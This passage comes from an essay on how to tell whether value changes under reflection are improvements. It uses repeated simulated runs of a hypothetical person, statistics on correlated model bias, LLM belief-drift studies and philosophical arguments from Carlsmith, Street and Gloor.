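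This method would give the contracting process in the earlier equations a slope of 0.12 after twenty steps, since 12% of any initial difference remains. Perez and colleagues found that attraction was stronger with more open-ended instructions and varied with the model and the property. Reflection on values is a very open-ended task, so simulated runs may be especially prone to this attraction.

Groups of models can even leave the range of opinions they started with. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a classic mathematical account of group opinion, each person averages what others think with what she thought at first. An average can't lie outside the range of the numbers being averaged, so a group that starts between 40 and 60 must stay there. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that some families of language models stay within their starting range, while others can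 leave it. In the families that can leave it, each model also moves towards an anchor of its own, which can lie outside the range.

Suppose simulated Noras who start at 20, 40 and 60 all finish at 70. Good reasons might have led them there, or the model might be biased toward 70. As with a slanted adviser, the experimenter can check by replacing the model and keeping the books and arguments the same.

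### When 160 runs count as two

All the runs that use one model share whatever slant that model has. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ (rho). If the error in each run has a part that all runs share and a part of its own, ρ is the proportion of the total variance that comes from the shared part. When n runs all have the same correlation with each other, their average is as precise as the average of this many independent runs:

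effective number of runs = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For 160 runs and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of runs is 160/80.5, or about 2. More runs would not help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. At a correlation of 0.1, the same 160 runs would count as about nine independent runs. Survey researchers use this formula when they interview many people from the same village, whose answers tend to be alike.

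Suppose each run has its own error with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the model's slant, which all runs share, also has a standard deviation of 6. Averaging 160 runs reduces the first kind of error to about half a point but does not reduce the slant. If the model adds six points to every run, change A will average +20 when Nora's own reasons would support only +14, and all sixteen conditions will agree.

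The runs don't reveal ρ, because a slant they all share never appears as a difference between them. The experimenter could estimate it by simulating people whose real answers she knows, as Park and colleagues did, and checking whether repeated runs make the same mistakes. She could also divide the runs among several models. With eight models, 20 runs each and the same figures, the 160 runs would count as about 15 independent runs, provided the models' slants were independent. The slants probably aren't entirely independent, since developers train their models on much of the same text, and the three models in the study by Atif and colleagues erred in the same direction.

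A slant shared by every run does less harm to comparisons between conditions. If the model adds six points to every run, Nora's results with volunteers and with libertarians rise equally, and the difference of 30 in change B remains. An ensemble from a single model is therefore better at showing that a change depends on the company Nora keeps than at showing that a stable change is an improvement. This advantage disappears if the model's slant varies with the company, as it might if the model has a stereotype of how people behave among libertarians.

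### What to do when the runs disagree

Change B has failed the test, but the experimenter can still learn from how it failed. She might first read the transcripts to see whether one group departed from the script. If a volunteer described a relief camp she had worked in, Nora had a reason in those runs that was missing from the others. The experimenter would then need to do new runs in which both groups report the same facts. If she instead declared afterwards that the difference was justified, she could excuse any failure that way.

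Nora could also continue the runs. If the gap between the two kinds of company falls from 30 points to 15 after another six months, it may eventually disappear, and she has a reason to wait before making large commitments. If it grows to 45, more time is unlikely to settle the matter.

In every condition, Nora came to think that she should give at least slightly more. Meanwhile, she can act on that much and treat the rest as undecided. Similarly, where people's future wishes have a large spread, Yudkowsky wants an AI acting on behalf of humankind to leave options open and wait for people to decide. For Nora, this would favour a cancellable monthly donation over a binding lifelong pledge.

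Yudkowsky would require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose Nora considers selling her flat and giving away the proceeds. In twelve conditions she ends the year mildly in favour, and in the other four she is certain that she would regret it. By his rule, the four could be enough to stop the sale, because he also considers how strong and settled each preference is. In his example, a strong and settled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. He gives no formula for the weights, so whoever reads an ensemble would have to choose them.

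When the disagreement is too great to interpret, Yudkowsky's AI leaves the question pending and calls a programmer, suspends its work or shuts itself down in a controlled way. He insists that an attempt to work out what people would want must "fail visibly and safely". A system that reported only the average for change B would fail invisibly, by acting on a figure that hardly any run had reached. Leike likewise wanted people to take part in important decisions, and suggested sending a chatbot's answer to human reviewers when a simulated panel rejected it.

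Leaving options open can have drawbacks, and it isn't always possible. If the flood relief has to arrive this week, keeping the money is also a decision, and none of the sixteen conditions supports it. Nora might then give the small extra amount that even her runs with the libertarians supported.

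## Where the test gives the wrong answer

An experimenter can follow all of these steps and still misjudge a change. The test gives a false pass when a change recurs in every run but isn't an improvement, and a false failure when a sound change appears in only a few runs. Both errors have remedies, but some remedies for false failures also cause more false passes.

### Changes that pass without being improvements

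Carlsmith describes false passes that can occur without a slanted adviser. Suppose a novel with no falsehoods or errors of logic regularly turns its readers into egoists, who ultimately care only about their own good. You consider yourself an altruist, but you learn that the novel would do the same to you. After reading it, you would say it had shown you a more compelling way to live. Your present self might call the change brainwashing. Carlsmith asks which view is true, and whether the question has an answer.

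He credits another case to the researcher Carl Shulman. In it, people who spend time in a bliss-producing machine regularly come to regard it as the highest good, because their brains receive such strong reward signals. Reward also helps to explain why people value travel, good food and romantic love, and the machine's signals differ from those only in strength. Anyone who dismisses the machine's effect as addiction because it works through reward therefore has to explain why love is different.

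If all of Nora's runs included the novel, she would end nearly all of them as an egoist and the change would pass. The experimenter could widen the perturbations by adding an equally gripping novel about generosity and varying which one Nora reads first. If she always sided with the book she had read last, the change would fail, as it should. But if she became an egoist in either order, the change would still wrongly pass. The experimenter could also leave the egoist novel out of some runs, in which Nora would presumably remain an altruist. An admirer of the novel would object that those runs withheld something she needed to know.

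Carlsmith and Shulman also discussed a different check, which is to distrust any persuasion that would have worked whatever its content. To apply it, an experimenter could keep the speaker and reverse the message. If a fiery orator can convince Nora equally well that she owes strangers everything and that she owes them nothing, his success is little evidence for either view. Carlsmith sees limits to this check. People become attached to whatever town and family they grow up in, and hardly anyone considers that manipulation. An idea might also overpower people because of its particular content, as the egoist novel may do, and then no reversed version would work.

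In the most extreme case, an idea that is in some sense wrong would take over every version of a person on the way to full information, whatever they did to avoid it. Comparing runs could not detect the error, because every run would contain the idea. Carlsmith calls this worry exotic and notes that it fits badly with the view, associated with David Hume, that a fully informed mind could value anything at all. If that view is right, at least some versions should escape the idea.

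Watching the runs while they happen might help. Carlsmith imagines a crowd of copies of himself supervising one copy as it explores a risky line of thought. A commenter on his essay suggests locking the explorers in a secure room and reading their conclusion only if they all pass a lie-detector test while denying that they met a dangerous idea. This would catch explorers who knew that something had gone wrong, but not one who sincerely mistook a dangerous idea for an insight.

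### Biases that every starting point shares

The experimenter can also vary the starting values. If Nora reaches the same view after starting as an egoist, a utilitarian and a devout Catholic, the view probably doesn't depend on her initial convictions. But this can't remove a bias that all the starting points share.

Evolution may have produced such a bias, which is why Street challenged moral realists to explain how evolution's influence on our values relates to the independent moral truths they believe in. If the two are unrelated, our values could be even roughly correct only by a remarkable coincidence. A realist could answer that our ancestors survived partly because they could recognize moral truths. Street thinks biology explains our values better without such truths.

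In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) defends realists against Street's argument by considering two possibilities. If pleasure is usually good, then evolution led us towards a truth when it made us value pleasure. If pleasure isn't usually good, our values are badly wrong and realists should accept that. Either way, Street's argument doesn't add to the doubts realists already had. This may rescue realism, but it doesn't help the perturbation test much. A realist has to assume that pleasure is usually good before trusting runs that agree about it, so the agreement adds little evidence.

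*Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, which defends Street, discusses two other replies. Katia Vavova argues that Street's reasoning would lead to scepticism about everything. Derek Parfit argues that Street's own alternative to realism implies that nothing matters. If Vavova is right, no way of checking beliefs could meet Street's standard, so the perturbation test is no worse than other methods in this respect.

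For anti-realists, an evolved value isn't mistaken merely because evolution produced it. Street argues they can accept that many nonrational causes shaped our values. They may still reject a particular evolved tendency, such as favouring one's own group, if it conflicts with other things they care about. So agreement that comes from evolution is a false pass mainly by realist standards. Replacing people with language models wouldn't remove the bias, since models learn from human writing.

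A rigid reasoner passes the test because it gives the same answer in every run, so an ensemble needs a control with new facts that ought to matter. But holding firm isn't always a fault. Gloor points out that Jeremy Bentham already supported abolishing slavery, equal rights for women and legalizing homosexual acts in the late eighteenth century. If Bentham had kept those views in every run, he would have looked rigid, but most people today would say he was right.

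### Whether the direction was predictable

A shared push may also be detectable if someone could have predicted the direction of the change beforehand. A rational person's present confidence in a claim should equal the average of the confidence levels she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Statisticians call this the martingale property. If Nora expects tomorrow's evidence to make her more confident on average, she should be more confident already.

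Suppose an altruist thinks there is a 10% chance that egoism is right. She can't rationally expect more than a one in nine chance of ending the year 90% sure of it, and even that assumes she would otherwise end the year certain that egoism is wrong (1/9 × 90% + 8/9 × 0% = 10%). If she knows the novel will leave her 90% sure, she should either be 90% sure now or deny that its effect on her is good evidence. If she hears about the novel and remains an altruist, she has in effect chosen to distrust it. She might be wrong to, and Carlsmith doesn't think an accurate forecast settles the matter.

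The property restricts only what Nora could predict from what she already knows. Her teacher may be sure that a proof will convince her, but that doesn't make her irrational for doubting the theorem before she hears about the proof. To apply the check, the experimenter also has to look for a pattern across many different questions rather than count reruns of one question. If every rerun includes the same good argument, Nora should move the same way every time.

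He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for such a pattern in six language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models reasoned about forecasts, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference should accept a research paper. Another model read the reasoning and rated the confidence it expressed at each step from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a line to the ratings:

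change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant.

The slope, M, is the Martingale Score. A positive score means that the more strongly a model believed something, the more its belief tended to rise at the next step. When the models reasoned step by step, without debating a copy of themselves, the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for the papers and 0.103 for the contested opinions. At 0.103, a difference between two beliefs grows by about 10% per step. At that rate, a difference of 0.1 would reach 0.27 after ten steps. In the sensitive process from the earlier equations, differences grow faster, by 20% per step. Across the whole study, telling the models to think critically barely changed the average score, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction.

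Random errors in the ratings probably don't explain the positive scores. If the judge rates one step too high, its next rating will usually be lower, which reduces M. On the forecasts, scores further from zero were associated with less accurate predictions. Nobody could check whether the same was true of the contested opinions. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

Applying the formula to the earlier equations, with x in place of belief, shows which kinds of change the score can detect.

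| Process | Do the runs agree? | Expected score | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values never move | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Random walk | No | 0 | 0 |
| Same push at every step | Yes, on the direction | 0 | Not 0 |
| Contraction towards one view | Yes | −0.1 | Depends on the start |
| Sensitive process | No | +0.2 | Depends on the start |

A random walk scores zero on the Martingale Score, but reruns can detect it. A constant push also scores zero because it moves every belief equally, but it shows up in the average change. Contraction gives the same negative score whether Nora is moved by good reasons or by a slanted adviser, so the score can't distinguish the two. The score also assumes that Nora is estimating something, such as a moral truth or what she would value after reflection. If she is partly deciding what to care about, she may have no earlier estimate that could be biased.

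### Changes that fail but may be sound

An insight that is hard to reach may not recur. If each run has a one in ten chance of finding a certain proof, there is a 12% chance that none of twenty runs will find it. If only two of twenty mathematicians found a proof, the other eighteen would check it rather than reject the theorem because they had missed it. Similarly, if two versions of Nora find an unusual moral argument, the experimenter can show it to the others and count how many accept it after looking for mistakes.

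If two Noras came across the egoist novel and passed it on in this exchange, the rest would become egoists too. A mathematician can check each line of a proof without first accepting its conclusion, and can point to the line that fails, but a novel works more as a whole. Sharing is therefore a good remedy for arguments that people can examine in steps, but a risky one for anything that depends on its overall effect.

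Some insights may depend on a rare series of experiences. In one run, Nora might read Seneca on illness just before nursing her father after a stroke, and conclude that dignity matters more than comfort. Describing this to the other Noras may convey little of what she learned, and putting them all through the same experience would raise the problem of the novel again. But her new view may have consequences that others can check. If she can now predict which kinds of help patients resent, she has learned something about care, although this doesn't prove that dignity matters more.

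### Values that people partly create

A change can also fail to recur because reflection leaves Nora with a choice. Gloor considers two views of idealized values. They may already be there for a person to discover, in which case open-minded reflection would lead to a single answer, or people may have to create them by forming convictions, which means making a moral outlook part of who they are. He thinks the truth lies in between. Forming a conviction isn't entirely voluntary, because people sometimes can't help feeling confident once they know the details of a debate.

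Gloor compares moral views to mountains in fog. If the fog lifts to show several mountains, two people can climb different ones without either being mistaken, and a third may see them all clearly and still feel undecided. He thinks there is no ideal moment to stop exploring and commit. But reflection that never leads to commitments may never produce an answer.

Carlsmith goes further, holding that people must actively create themselves and that what they would value under other conditions is only one more fact to respond to. When a friend worried that his own idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith thought the friend could reject that self, along with the parts of him that had led to it. On this view, even a unanimous ensemble would be only advice to Nora, and she would be free to choose if it were divided. Carlsmith admits that he can't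 fully explain how such a choice avoids being arbitrary, though he expects it to differ from choosing among options when you don't care which you get.

One objection is that anyone could excuse drift in this way. Nora might call her generosity a conviction when she had merely wanted the volunteers to like her. Gloor offers a partial answer, which is that leaving some of one's values unsettled is a problem only if the person would reflect differently once they noticed the assumptions behind their thinking. The experimenter could therefore show Nora the results of the other runs. If she learns that she would have given far less among libertarians and still wants to be the person she became, her values look more like a choice. If she loses confidence, the volunteers probably influenced her more than she had realized. This check would miss thorough brainwashing, because the victim would endorse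 the result, but it could detect influences that work only while she is unaware of them.

### When divergent runs approve of each other

The Noras could also judge one another. If the one who spent the year with volunteers and the one who spent it with libertarians read each other's diaries, each might think the other had made a mistake, or might see a good life that she could have been content to live.

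If the two Noras approve of each other, whether the test has failed depends on the claim being tested. The runs count against the claim that reflection requires Nora to give a large share of her income. They are compatible with the claim that reflection permits a range of values, and the Noras' approval of each other supports that claim. That may be all she needs for a private decision, but if the two Noras shared a bank account, they would still have to agree on how much to give.

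Approval in only one direction would be more informative. If the libertarians' Nora thinks she would be wiser with the volunteers' values, but the volunteers' Nora doesn't think the reverse, that favours the volunteers' values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed for collecting such judgments from different people. Participants consider a situation, such as how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion, and judge whether someone would become wiser by following one value instead of another. The researchers link the values into a "moral graph" and look for those that people consider wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought both the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

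If the experimenter uses an ensemble, easygoing Noras might approve of every outcome, which would make their approval uninformative. To check for this, she should include an outcome they ought to reject, such as a life spent eating bricks. The experimenter should also ask each Nora whether she herself would be content with each outcome, because people can respect someone's convictions while thinking them wrong.

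### Who decides what is relevant

Leaving the egoist novel out of some runs is a fair perturbation if and only if the novel offers no reason to become an egoist. The experimenter could try to settle this by running another ensemble in which Nora reflects on what counts as a reason, but would then have to justify that ensemble's perturbations too.

Carlsmith describes the same regress in the idea of a perfect reflection procedure. Suppose the right values for you are whatever ten copies of you would choose after a thousand years of thought, if another ten copies had spent a thousand years checking each step. He wonders why the procedure shouldn't use a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another round of checking. It feels to him like a game in which each player tries to name a larger number.

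Nora could end the regress by relying on her present views about relevance, but that would again keep her early mistakes from being corrected. People also judge methods by their results, so Nora may reasonably doubt a way of reflecting that would make her give up a value she cherishes. Appealing instead to the views she would hold after ideal reflection is circular. Carlsmith compares this to choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best system.

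Economists have a version of this problem. Edelman and colleagues note that some economists exclude choices people make under "ancillary conditions" such as addiction, while others try to correct preferences for bias. The theory of preferences doesn't identify the ancillary conditions or define full information, so economists have to bring in outside judgments about what is good for people.

Medical researchers also begin with assumptions about what is relevant, but later results can correct them. If they ignore kidney function and patients with weak kidneys become ill, they will learn that it mattered. An experimenter who wrongly dismisses a moral reason may never see evidence of the mistake.

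She could at least find out how much the verdicts depend on her assumptions by asking a volunteer, a libertarian and a priest to write separate lists of perturbations, then running the test with each list. The change in how much distant suffering matters to Nora might pass on all three. The change in her giving might pass only on the priest's, because he regards fellowship as a source of moral knowledge and so doesn't vary the people around her. The comparison would show which verdicts stay the same whichever list she uses, though it wouldn't justify any of the lists.

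A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests another approach, in which people improve the conditions for reflection in small steps and trust each step enough to let it guide the next. They would begin with obvious improvements, such as removing the threat of extinction. The commenter concedes that even simple steps involve value judgments, and that the method becomes much less useful once people have fixed the most urgent problems.

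### Checking how the change happened

An experimenter can also examine the reasoning within a single run. Keswani and colleagues argue that developers need to know why people's moral preferences changed before deciding whether an AI system should follow the change. Published criteria can help judge this.

Edelman and colleagues draw on philosophical accounts in which one value improves on another if it corrects an error or omission. When two values conflict, a third may improve on both by explaining when each should take priority. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect for the person they are talking to, which sometimes calls for frankness and sometimes for restraint. Under these criteria, the rare argument that only two runs found could still count as reflection, because a critic can examine the correction it makes. Critics can also ask the egoist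 what her earlier altruism overlooked. If she can say only that she now sees the truth, the change looks worse.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used different criteria to study conversations between people and the AI assistant Claude. They counted a change as genuine moral learning if the person thought through the AI's view and felt the result represented their own values. Signs of learning included pushing back before agreeing, and saying "I've decided" instead of "you convinced me". They counted a change as distortion only if the person adopted a value because of the AI and later regretted or disowned it.

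A study of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 found no clear case of distorted values, though it warns that people may not notice a distortion or return to report it. Because a case counts as distortion only if the person regrets the change, a contented convert to egoism would never count, however the conversion happened. Carlsmith's cases are difficult because the person has no regrets.

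Good explanations can also mislead. People may invent a principle after the fact to justify a judgment, as Schwitzgebel suspected of the philosophers, and a language model may produce whatever reasoning its training rewarded. *The Specification Trap* (2025) distinguishes AI systems that respond to reasons from those that only simulate doing so, but acknowledges that it has no sufficient test to tell them apart.

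Nora's two years show why examining the steps can't replace the ensemble. If she reads Singer first, she can say he made her notice people she had overlooked, and if she reads Seneca first, she can say he made her notice how little she had thought about her own character. Both changes correct an omission, and you have to compare the two years to see that the order of the books decided which correction won. The experimenter could then ask both Noras to look for a more comprehensive value that explains when strangers' needs come first and when her own commitments do. The order would no longer matter if they arrived at the same value, but otherwise Nora would be left with two coherent ways to live.
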